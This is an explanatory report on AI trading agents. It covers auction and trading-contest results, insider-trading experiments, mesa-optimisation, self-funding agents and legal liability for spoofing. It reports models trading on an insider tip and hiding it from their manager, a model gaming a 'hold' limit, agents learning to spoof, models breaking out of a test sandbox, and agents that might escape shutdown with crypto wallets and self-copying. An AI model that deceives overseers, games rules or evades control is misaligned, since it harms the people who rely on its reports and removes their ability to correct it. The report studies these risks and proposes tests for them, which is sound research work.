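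The design lets researchers vary the model, the data and the risk limits separately, which no single experiment described here has done. A particularly useful test would be whether agents from different suppliers still sell together when they share a news feed or a loss limit. But portfolio managers decide more slowly than the agents that place orders second by second, so even a reassuring result from Logos would be weak evidence about a crash that ends within minutes.

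## What do agents built on language models do when told to make money?

A language-model agent receives its objective as a sentence in a prompt, such as "maximise your profit", rather than as a numerical reward. The sentence usually leaves out details that a formula would specify, including how much risk to accept. The model fills these gaps with habits from its training, so two models can trade differently when given the same instruction.

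### One instruction, two trades

Suppose an agent has to sell one item before a market closes. It isn't allowed to sell for less than $1.50, and its owner has told it to maximise profit. The highest bid is $1.80 and the cheapest competing offer is $2.30.

One reading of the instruction is to secure a profit, so the agent accepts the bid and earns 30 cents. Another is to get the best price, so the agent offers the item at $2.29 and would earn 79 cents if it sells. Holding out pays more on average if the probability of a sale at that price is above 38% (30 divided by 79), but the agent has no figure for that probability. Either choice is a reasonable way to follow the owner's instruction.

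Commercial models differ in a similar way. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, placed three of them in a market like this one and told them to maximise profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically traded while the best bid and the best offer were still about 50 cents apart, as in the example. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap had almost closed. Gemini's written reasoning used more words like "maximize" and "increment" while it waited, and more like "secure" and "guarantee" when it traded. The researchers warn that this text may not reveal why it switched.

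An owner could add "sell before the close, even for a gain of ten cents", but it is hard to foresee every gap in the instructions. The start-up Nof1 ran into several while preparing a trading contest for language models. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, early prompts used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, which left some models unable to settle on an action. The prompts also listed prices from newest to oldest. Despite explicit notes, several models read them as oldest to newest, which would make a rising market look like a falling one.

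Models also have investment preferences that nobody wrote into the prompt. Ren and colleagues describe research in which most models favoured technology stocks and large companies, and stuck to their first judgement even as evidence against it accumulated. In other research they cover, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. An owner who asks for "the best shares" may therefore get the kinds of shares the model usually favours, or a recommendation copied from someone else.

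### Auctions among models and among people

These habits affect whether a market works. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people traded in double auctions, each knowing only their own limit (the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept). Prices still moved towards the competitive level, where buyers want as many units as sellers will supply.

Struski's team repeated Smith's basic design with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same model. The limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, so the competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00. Each market lasted five rounds of up to 300 turns, and the researchers ran ten markets per model. The table shows the final round.

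| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

Only the smallest model came close to the human pattern, in which pricing errors shrink from round to round. The larger GPT-5.4 made the fewest trades and the smallest gains because its agents usually improved their offers by a single cent. Closing a one-dollar gap takes 100 such steps, a third of all the turns in a round. Many rounds therefore ended before buyers and sellers had agreed on trades that would have benefited both. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades.

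Gode and Sunder's random bidding programs captured nearly the same share of the gains from trade as people did. Random bids vary widely and soon reach an acceptable price, whereas an agent that holds out for every cent can lose the whole trade. The two experiments had different rules, so the comparison is loose. The result also makes collusion harder to identify, because high prices among language models may just reflect slow bargaining.

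Language models have looked more rational than people in bubble experiments like Ouyang and Sui's. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning et al., 2025) found that models mostly kept the price near the asset's known value and varied less in their strategies than people, though Ouyang and Sui's results showed that this doesn't hold for every model. Bubble experiments also demand different skills from Smith's auction. An agent in a bubble experiment can work out the asset's value from its instructions, but traders in Smith's auction don't know the competitive price and have to discover it by bargaining.

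### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid for 17 days without human intervention. In this contest, called Alpha Arena, the models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date that let a trader bet on rising or falling prices with borrowed money. Their goal was to maximise profit, although each prompt also showed the model its current Sharpe ratio.

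Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes and its account details, but no news. It then decided whether to buy, sell short, hold or close a position. For each position, it also chose the size and how much to borrow, rated its confidence and wrote an exit plan.

Nof1 published the details of one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5. With about $10,260 in its account and another bet already open, the model bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth about $67,000, or six and a half times the account. Its exit plan was to close the position if the loss reached roughly $1,000 or if bitcoin rose to $111,000. The model kept to this plan through 443 consecutive prompts until bitcoin reached the higher price, for a profit of about $1,840 before fees.

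The organisers' final prompt encouraged fewer, larger positions because in early trials the models took many tiny profits that fees then erased. But the models chose the size of each position themselves, and with the same prompt Qwen's positions were often several times as large as those of GPT-5 or Gemini.

Accounts of the final results differ. The balances below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which attributes them to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. The returns come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

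| Model | Final balance | Return in the second account |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −62.7% |

In both, the same two models made a profit and GPT-5 came last. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also gives a 63% loss for GPT-5. The discrepancies in the middle of the rankings may come from prices taken at different times or from open positions.

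According to Sina, Qwen completed only 43 trades, while Gemini completed 238 and paid fees on all of them. Claude hardly ever bet on falling prices.

### Why one run says little about skill

Seventeen days is far too short to tell a good trader from a lucky one. The annualised Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 4.6 when measured over 17 days, compared with about 1.4 over six months.

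A direct comparison with chance comes from Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, who simulated random trading in the same coins with similar borrowing and frequency. Around 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. A random trader would have done as well as the leader about 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do so is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

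The true figure is probably lower, because the models traded the same coins at the same time, so their results were not independent. Even so, it was unremarkable that the leading model had doubled its money. Qwen lost most of its gain within about a week, and Ross concluded that none of the final results was better than random trading.

The differences in behaviour are more reliable than the ranking, since Nof1 had seen many of them in several trial runs. But they describe models given a particular prompt. The organisers found the models highly sensitive to small changes in wording, and the contest can't separate a model's own tendencies from its response to the prompt's risk rules.

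### Later contests

A second round began in November 2025 with eight models trading tokens linked to US technology stocks. ForkLog describes four contests. In the baseline contest, models had news and a memory of earlier trades. In the other three, models were told to preserve capital, were shown their rivals' results, or had to use high leverage (a large amount of borrowing) on every trade. Each model had $10,000 per contest, for a total of $320,000 across all models and contests.

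Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the combined portfolio lost about a third of its value, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of almost 35% in the contest that showed rivals' results. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. Qwen had been one of the most patient traders in the first round, so an owner can't assume that a model will trade the same way in a new market with a new prompt.

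A third round had not started by late November 2026. Azhang has said that language models can't make money by themselves and need sophisticated software and data around them. The results support the first claim, but Nof1 has an interest in the second because it is building tools for customers who want trading agents.

Models have also lost money on prediction markets, where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models each traded $10,000 of real money on the US exchange Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Four of the results were:

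| Model | Trades | Return |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% |

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) notes that all six lost between 16% and 31%, and links this to earlier evidence that leading models can estimate probabilities about as well as the market's consensus and still fail to break even. If a contract costs 60 cents and the agent puts the probability at 65%, the trade looks profitable. But when agent and market are equally accurate, much of that five-cent difference may be the agent's own error, and the agent pays trading costs either way, so its costs rise as it trades more. Losses in the table rise with the number of trades, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

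ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 contests of this type. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Headlines about winning models are therefore as poor a guide to expected performance as the best of many backtests.

These contests don't rule out skilled trading by language models. The models in them were old by late 2026, and they lacked a hedge fund's research data and fast execution. A firm with a profitable agent would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

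### The insider tip

An instruction to make money can conflict with a rule. Nof1 saw a harmless case in a trial that banned more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose by issuing a new trading plan with a neutral explanation and returning immediately to holding.

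In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, staged a more serious conflict. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* describes how they had GPT-4 play Alpha, an AI managing a fictional firm's investments. Alpha was under pressure to improve its results when a colleague told it about a merger that was not yet public. Trading on such information is illegal.

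According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 made the trade in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. No prompt contained an instruction to lie. The rate varied considerably with the wording of the instructions, and the strongest warning against illegal trading cut it to nearly zero.

GPT-4 is obsolete, but other researchers have repeated the scenario with newer models. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models from the Llama, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They combined four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five situations, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a high risk of being caught. They ran each combination 100 times per model.

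The researchers also compared a single agent with a team of three. One member gathered information, the second recommended a trade, and the third made the decision and reported to the manager. The table shows shares of all runs, before and after the researchers trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to insider trading.

| Behaviour | Single agent | Team | Single agent, honesty training | Team, honesty training |
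|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traded on the tip | 35% | 68% | 24% | 37% |
| Also hid this in the report | 32% | 62% | 19% | 32% |
| Also kept it hidden when questioned | 31% | 62% | 16% | 30% |

When the firm's survival was at stake, single agents traded on the tip in 42% of runs and teams in 96%. Nearly every agent that made the trade, whether alone or in a team, also concealed the reason. Teams deceived their managers more often mainly because they made the trade more often.

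Ethical instructions helped little in that situation, as teams that had them still kept up the deception in 80% of runs. Further training, in which a small honest model guided a larger one, cut this to 3%. A language model classified all these outcomes using fixed criteria. Some classifications may be wrong, but errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

### Whose objective is the agent pursuing?

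Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether Alpha is a profit-maximiser that lies when lying is profitable, using two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each model played Alpha after it had traded on the tip. The manager, Amy, asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model favoured answering "no".

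The models concealed the tip more often when Amy didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is evidence of more than random error, because a false answer is useful only if the listener can be misled. But the effect depended heavily on the question's phrasing. For Qwen, it was 25 points with positive phrasing and one point with negative phrasing.

Shkolnikov then told Alpha to maximise quarterly returns and varied whether concealment would preserve the trade's gains or forfeit them. A profit-maximiser should conceal in the first case and confess in the second. With positive phrasing, the instruction increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment made money and by 3 when it lost money, while Qwen's rose by 9 and 4. Checks on whether the models had properly registered the payoffs fell short, so this result is tentative. But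 it suggests that "maximise returns" partly cues the model to play a certain kind of character, which may be secretive even when secrecy loses money.

Including the lie in the prompt made a larger difference. When the prompt told Alpha to present the trade as the result of public analysis, Gemma's preference for concealment rose by 48 points and Qwen's by 24, compared with a prompt that gave only the objective and a reason to hide the source. Shkolnikov argues that the original simulation can't show that a model has a deceptive goal of its own, because the researchers wrote the role, the objective and the pressure.

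This is a sound objection to claims about the model's own goals. It is less reassuring for a firm, which also gives its agent a role and an objective and may put it under pressure without noticing, for example by forwarding a sales target to its inbox.

### From a staged scenario to a firm

The 35% in the simulation is the share of agents that traded after receiving a profitable tip. How often misconduct would happen in a firm also depends on how often such tips arrive. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and one in 10,000 involves inside information. Over 250 trading days it would receive about 25 tips and, at the simulated rate, trade on about nine. Nine illegal trades a year would be a disaster for the firm, but a short trial would probably miss them because they would make up fewer than one in 25,000 decisions.

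The simulated rate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the scenario gives the agent one tempting tip at a moment of crisis, whereas a real tip would arrive among thousands of other messages. Real firms can also block trades in companies about which they hold inside information. The rate could be too low because future systems may use teams of agents instead of a lone agent. Ren and colleagues describe designs that copy the structure of a trading firm, with separate analyst, trader and risk-manager agents, and teams broke the rules most often in the newer tests.

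The percentages from the two newer studies also can't be applied to the commercial models a bank might license, because both studies used open models, whose developers train them differently.

Many firms may not let a language model make the final decision. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), which simulates a trader in a historical collusion case, points out that a model may instead supply information to other trading systems. It could still distort that information. If an agent turned an inside tip into an anonymous "strong buy" signal, the system placing the order would have no sign of the signal's source.

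A firm can get a more relevant estimate by planting fictitious tips in an isolated copy of its own system, with its usual prompts, tools and message traffic. It should compare the resulting orders with those from otherwise identical runs without the tips, because an agent's report may not mention the tip.

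## Could general intelligence arise by accident in a trading system?

The models that hid an insider tip had broad abilities before anyone asked them to trade, because their developers had trained them on huge amounts of text. A more speculative worry is that a system trained only to make money could develop broad abilities without its developers planning it or even noticing. "Unintended intelligence" can refer to this or to something much more modest, and the evidence for the two differs.

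| What arises unplanned | Example | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy nobody foresaw | An agent learns to spoof | Yes, in simulations, but in no well-documented live case |
| A model of other traders, perhaps with a goal that differs from the training objective | An agent keeps buying bonds because that used to pay | Partly: some language models track what a listener knows, but nobody has shown a separate goal in a trading agent |
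| Broad ability outside markets | A trading system can also write software or negotiate a contract | No |

A system can find a brilliant strategy that nobody foresaw without being generally intelligent. Brunnermeier recalls the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake. The move helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo could only play Go. A trading agent that learns to spoof has likewise found a strategy within one small set of actions.

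### A goal that nobody specified

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimisation for one way a trained system can end up with a goal of its own. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks may be like the bottle cap and do no such search themselves. If training produces a network that does run its own search, the network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective.

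The developer chooses the training objective but not the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. During training, the goals "reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward. If the agent has learned the second goal and later enters a maze with blue doors, it may skilfully navigate to some other red object.

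In Brunnermeier's financial example, a system trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns during decades of falling interest rates might learn the goal of holding long-term bonds, which gain most when rates fall. A portfolio that gains about 10% when rates fall by one percentage point loses about the same when they rise by one. The system would do well throughout training and badly once rates rose, even if its owner had specified the objective perfectly. But a simple habit of buying bonds would produce the same losses. To show that the system had a goal, a researcher would need to see it search for new ways to hold bonds, for example by finding a substitute when its owner blocked the usual purchase.

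Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to explain when training would favour an internal search:

optimisation per situation = (P − f) / N + x

P is the total optimisation that training supplies, and N is the number of situations that each need a different strategy. Building a search into the network uses up f, and the search then contributes x in every situation. Suppose P is 1,000, f is 600 and x is 20:

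| Different situations | Rules of thumb only | With an internal search |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.4 |

Rules of thumb work better than search only when a system faces few kinds of situation. The formula is a sketch, and nobody knows the real values for a trading system, but it suggests that mesa-optimisation is less likely in an agent that only splits up large orders than in one that trades every kind of asset on every kind of news. Hubinger and colleagues also expect more of it in systems that must predict people, who are optimisers themselves, and less in systems that must answer quickly.

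An agent that stores a separate value for every situation in a table can't run an internal search, so it can't plan or pursue a hidden goal. The Q-learning traders in Dou and colleagues' experiment were of this kind, and they still learned to punish their rivals. Koulouris and Campajola's agents also punished deviations, but they used neural networks, which could run such a search. Their behaviour alone can't show whether they did, because a learned reflex to falling prices could look the same.

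The best evidence that a trading agent can track what someone else knows comes from Shkolnikov's tests, in which models hid the insider tip more often if the manager didn't already know about it. But those models had learned about people from text. An agent can also model other traders without having a separate goal. Flo, Hall's hypothetical agent, would study other traders closely and pursue only the return its owner asked for.

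### The case for an accident

Trading could arguably produce general intelligence, because almost any knowledge about the world could help an agent earn more. A drought in Brazil can raise the price of coffee, and a court ruling on a patent can halve the value of a drug company. If developers keep adding data and computing power, training might favour an agent with a working understanding of weather and law, and eventually of many other subjects.

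General intelligence could conceivably arise by accident in a trading system, because something similar happened with language models. Developers trained them to predict the next word of a text, and they became able to translate, write programs and answer legal questions, although nobody had trained them separately for each task.

Finance also has money, records going back decades, and feedback within seconds on many trades. *The Awakening Marketplace*, an essay that presents stock trading as a route to superintelligence, uses the example of James Simons, who earned an estimated $6 billion between 2005 and 2007, essentially by trading with computers. Trading firms are secretive because a strategy loses value when others copy it. If one of them built a system with surprising abilities, outsiders might not find out for years.

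In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that capable systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and improve their own abilities, because these steps help with almost any goal. Money buys computing power, data and human labour, so a capable agent could find it useful whether its final goal was to cure a disease or to hold long-term bonds.

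A superintelligence may want to get rich, which would give it a reason to trade, but this doesn't explain how trading would make a system intelligent. *The Awakening Marketplace* wrongly concludes from the first point that trading is a well-funded path towards superintelligence.

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), a popular book on the dangers of human-level and superhuman AI, introduced a wider audience to the suggestion that general AI might first appear in finance. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because trading firms already let software act on its own in a competitive setting and language models could do very little.

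Some people in the field did try to connect general intelligence with trading. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", was chief scientist of Aidyia, a company that launched a hedge fund in 2016. Metz (2016) reported in *The Rise of the Artificially Intelligent Hedge Fund* that AI made all of the fund's stock trades without human intervention. Goertzel said that if everyone at the company died, "it would keep trading". A very simple program can also run without people, so this independence doesn't show how broad the system's abilities were.

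O'Reilly's *Financial Singularity*, a textbook chapter, discusses whether competition between AI systems could lead to a singularity in finance, and uses a separate term, "artificial financial intelligence". Distinguishing this from general intelligence is useful because a system could outperform every human investor and still have no ability outside markets.

### Why profit is a poor training signal

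A price contains very little information about the event that moved it. Suppose an agent learns enough about droughts to predict the direction of the coffee price on 52% of days instead of 50%. With one forecast a day, it takes about 2,500 trading days, or ten years, for this advantage to exceed chance by two standard errors. Until then, the agent's reward rises and falls mostly for other reasons, and training may strengthen a useless habit or discard the knowledge about droughts. Over-pruning in the collusion experiments was a mild case of this problem, and those agents had only 15 order sizes to choose from.

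A model can learn far more about the world from text than from prices. An article about a drought explains which crops need rain, what farmers do when it fails and how governments respond. A model that predicts the article word by word gets feedback on each of these points. An agent that sees only the coffee price gets a single number, which combines the effects of the drought with those of a strike at a port, a change in the exchange rate and a fund that needed cash.

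Trading more often gives an agent more data, mostly about the order book, since that is the main influence on price changes within a second. An agent that makes millions of rapid trades learns a great deal about queues and cancellations, but it still has only one harvest a year from which to learn about coffee. Forecasting thousands of assets at once helps, though many of them rise and fall together and so provide fewer independent examples than their number suggests.

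The agent is also limited to buying, selling, changing a price or waiting, so even one with excellent forecasts gets no practice at writing a program or persuading a client. A model that has to respond in microseconds must also be small. Slower funds could use much larger models, but in 2024 Hall understood that firms used deep learning to look for trading signals and left the trading to more traditional, predictable algorithms.

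Models trained on trading profit have learned narrow behavior. In Tran and Yu's experiment, some of the small language models learned to order the exact value shown in their prompt. They already had some command of language, and the reward taught them a very simple rule. Models of that size aren't a strong test of what a very large one would learn, but the experiment shows that a profitable strategy may need very little understanding.

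These objections are strongest against a system that starts from nothing and learns from prices alone, and weaker if a firm trains a large language model further on trading results. The model would already have broad abilities, and the extra training might make it better at long-range planning or at concealing its intentions. The accident would then be a change in a system that was already general. This seems a more realistic concern, because a firm would only have to combine two things that already exist.

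### What DeepSeek shows

DeepSeek is the closest thing to a real case of general AI coming out of a trading firm. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to choose its trades, and the fund bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. In 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence.

DeepSeek's researchers then took the same approach as other AI laboratories. They trained the V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, they added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and did not use trading profit as the reward. If High-Flyer's trading models had acquired general abilities by themselves, the fund probably would not have needed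 a new company to develop those abilities from text.

The case does support the part of the argument about resources. A successful fund can pay for chips and specialists without outside investors who want quick revenue. A regulator interested in who might build advanced AI next therefore has a reason to look at trading firms as well as technology companies. But funding AI research with trading profits does not show that trading itself makes software intelligent, just as Google's funding of much of its AI research with advertising does not show that advertising does.

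DeepSeek's history is poor evidence for the concern about secrecy, since the company published its methods and let anyone download its models. A fund that wanted to keep such a model for its own trading would have done neither, and outsiders would know much less about it. The lack of other known cases is therefore only moderately reassuring.

There is little sign that DeepSeek's origins made its models good traders, since its small profit in Alpha Arena could easily have been luck.

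### Agents with their own money

An agent can become hard to stop without general intelligence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), describes "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and may have their own cryptocurrency wallets and online accounts. Somebody could release one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape its restricted environment and copy itself.

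In principle, a trading agent could use its profits to rent computers, run copies of itself on them and carry on after its owner had lost control. Cryptocurrency makes this easier because whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the money, and a program can hold a key without a bank account or proof of identity. A bank can also suspend an account and reverse some payments, while blockchain payments are final by design.

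Allen and colleagues connect this to Omohundro's argument that an agent with an ordinary goal may still gain from acquiring money and avoiding shutdown. A badly specified objective would also do more damage if nobody could switch the agent off and correct it.

A wallet alone doesn't put an agent beyond human control, though. The agent still runs on somebody's computers, and if it depends on a commercial language model, the provider can cut off its access. Much of its money would probably be in stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue the best-known ones, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it.

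The agent must also cover its costs. If computing costs $50 a day, or $18,250 a year, an agent with $10,000 needs an annual return of about 183% to keep running. Four of the six models in Alpha Arena lost money. But an agent with $365,000 could pay the same bill from a safe return of 5%, without any trading skill. How long an agent could support itself may therefore depend less on its intelligence than on how much money it receives or steals.

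Most existing projects are a long way from this. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined ten crypto investment-agent projects and found that only three traded pooled funds, while five just gave advice or simulated trades. Giza, a service that moves customers' money between crypto investments, had 30,000 agents managing about $6.9 million from customers' own wallets, or roughly $230 each. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) notes that companies are also connecting agents to bank accounts and card networks, where an operator can more easily step in.

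Technical barriers may fall faster than financial ones. Allen and colleagues cite experiments in which existing models created a working copy of themselves on the same machine. In another set of tests, from 2025, models could not yet copy themselves onto outside computers. They managed many of the separate steps but struggled particularly with identity checks. Models have improved a great deal since then. Allen and colleagues also cite an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of the tasks leading agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they note signs that the pace is increasing.

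Models have also left their test environments. According to Brunnermeier, OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 that models taking a cyber-security test had exploited an unknown flaw, reached the open internet and broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such actions. The incident shows that an agent can break out of a closed environment while pursuing an ordinary goal, as Allen and colleagues imagine an agent built for ordinary work might do, but it isn't evidence of a drive to survive.

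### Observations that would change the assessment

Accidental general intelligence would look much more plausible if a system trained from scratch on market data got better at unrelated tasks as its trading improved. A firm could test whether such a system learns to forecast electricity demand or hospital admissions faster than an untrained network. Some advantage would be unsurprising, since all three tasks involve patterns over time. A growing advantage on tasks that have little in common with price forecasting would be more worrying. If ever larger market models kept improving only at trading, the worry should fade.

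A firm that has trained a language model further on profit can compare it with the same model before that training. It can give both versions tests of planning, deception and resistance to shutdown that have nothing to do with finance. It can also look for an unwanted goal by separating things that always went together in training. For example, an agent trained while interest rates were falling could trade in a simulation where rates rise and all the evidence favours selling bonds. Holding on to the bonds would be a warning sign, and finding a way around a limit on buying them would be a stronger one.

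The most alarming evidence would be a self-funding agent that kept paying for its own computers for months without new money from a person, or that resumed on another machine after its owner tried to shut it down. A model that completed every step of copying itself to outside computers in a controlled test, including the identity checks, would also be a reason for more concern. There would be less reason for concern if owners, hosting companies and stablecoin issuers repeatedly stopped a test agent within minutes in unannounced drills, provided that the agent had a real chance to get away.

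## Who is liable when no person intended the manipulation?

A trading agent normally has an owner whom a regulator can fine. But much of the law against manipulation depends on what a person intended, and an agent that learned to spoof on its own may have done so without anyone at the firm knowing.

### Why intent matters

Suppose two traders each bid for 4,000 shares and cancel two seconds later. One wanted the shares until bad news arrived, while the other, a spoofer, never wanted them and bid to push up the price. The exchange's records show the same messages for both. Market makers cancel orders all day for honest reasons, so US law mainly uses intent to distinguish them from spoofers.

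| Rule | Key words | What a regulator must show |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing in futures (Commodity Exchange Act) | "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" | Intent |
| US fraud in futures and commodities (CFTC Rule 180.1) | "intentionally or recklessly" | At least recklessness |
| US securities fraud (Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b)) | "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" | Intent or, in the appeals courts, recklessness |
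| EU and UK market abuse (Market Abuse Regulation, article 12) | "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" | A likely misleading effect |
| US competition law (Sherman Act, section 1) | "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" | An agreement |
| EU competition law (Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, article 101) | "agreements between undertakings" and "concerted practices" | An agreement or concerted practice |

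The spoofing ban has the strictest intent requirement of the US trading rules. In 2013 guidance, the CFTC said that spoofing requires "some degree of intent, or scienter, beyond recklessness", where scienter means a guilty state of mind. US courts describe recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates an obvious danger.

In the EU and the UK, a misleading order can break the rules whatever the trader intended, unless the trader shows that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The UK took a similar approach before the current regulation. In 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of market abuse against Winterflood, a market maker that the regulator had fined £4 million, and held that the regulator did not have to prove a manipulative purpose.

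*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) states that manipulation must be intentional in the US but not in the UK. This is roughly right for civil cases, although it leaves out the US rules that cover recklessness. Criminal law differs less between jurisdictions. The EU directive on criminal penalties covers intentional manipulation, and the UK offence of creating a misleading impression requires intent to create it.

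### An agent that learned to spoof

Suppose a firm trades futures with an agent that an outside developer trained only to make a profit. The agent uses a model licensed from an AI company, and a broker passes its orders to the exchange. The firm runs ordinary backtests and a month's trial with small orders, and finds nothing wrong. Once the agent can place large orders, it learns to post big bids, sell while the price is up, and then cancel the bids. It makes $400,000 before another trader complains.

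In the United States, a spoofing charge against the firm would probably fail, because nobody there intended to cancel the bids. The Commodity Exchange Act makes a firm liable for the acts of any "official, agent, or other person acting for" it, but a trading agent doesn't qualify because software is not a legal person. The CFTC could try to prove recklessness under its fraud rule instead, but the firm would cite its tests as evidence of care. The exchange might have an easier case, because CME's rules also prohibit orders entered with "reckless disregard" for their adverse impact on orderly trading.

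What counts as an obvious danger changes as evidence accumulates. In 2022, Byrd's agent learned to spoof from a reward based only on money. A firm that now lets a learning market maker post and cancel large orders without checking for spoofing is ignoring a published risk.

The training method also matters. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) notes that an agent trained only on recorded prices can't learn that manipulation is profitable, because its orders never move those prices. The study therefore trained its agent in a simulated market that reacted to the agent's orders, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of strategies and keeps the most successful. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the agent learned to "pump and dump", buying to attract trend-followers and then selling to them. A firm that trains its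 agent in a responsive simulator, or lets it keep learning in the live market, has more reason to look for manipulation.

In the EU or the UK, the firm would probably have broken the rules as soon as its bids were likely to mislead. Its tests might reduce the fine but wouldn't be a defence. EU countries must set the maximum fine for firms at no less than €15 million or 15% of annual turnover, and their regulators can also take the $400,000. In the US, the firm might keep that money if the CFTC could not prove any violation.

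The trader who supervises the agent faces little risk under the US spoofing ban while the pattern remains unnoticed. An alert raises that risk, because a trader who understands what the bids do and lets them continue starts to look like someone who intends them. The EU rule extends to people who "participate in the decision" to trade for a firm, but it's unclear whether switching on an agent counts as taking part in its later decisions. UK traders must act with "due skill, care and diligence" under the FCA's conduct rules, so the FCA could penalise a careless trader who knew nothing about the spoofing.

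The outside developer would be hard to prosecute in the US. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* reports the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's view that people who build an AI trader without manipulative intent may escape responsibility under current US rules. Prosecutors failed to convict even a developer whose customer spoofed on purpose. Jitesh Thakkar built software for Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty in 2016. At Thakkar's 2019 trial, the judge threw out the conspiracy charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and the government dropped them.

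Developers of ordinary software receive instructions that can serve as evidence of intent. A jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015 after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted a program that worked "like a decoy". The developer of a learning agent may have been told only to "maximise profit".

The broker would mainly be liable for failures in its own controls. In the EU and the UK, it must report suspicious orders to the regulator. Under US futures law, a broker is liable for aiding a client's violation only if it did so wilfully. Ignoring repeated alerts would therefore put it at much greater risk of liability than just passing on the orders.

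The supplier of a general-purpose model is furthest from the trades and probably the least likely of the five to be held liable. That could change if it sold a complete trading agent, advertised the agent's profits and monitored the agent's orders. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they cover injury and damage to property or data, not the trading losses of other investors.

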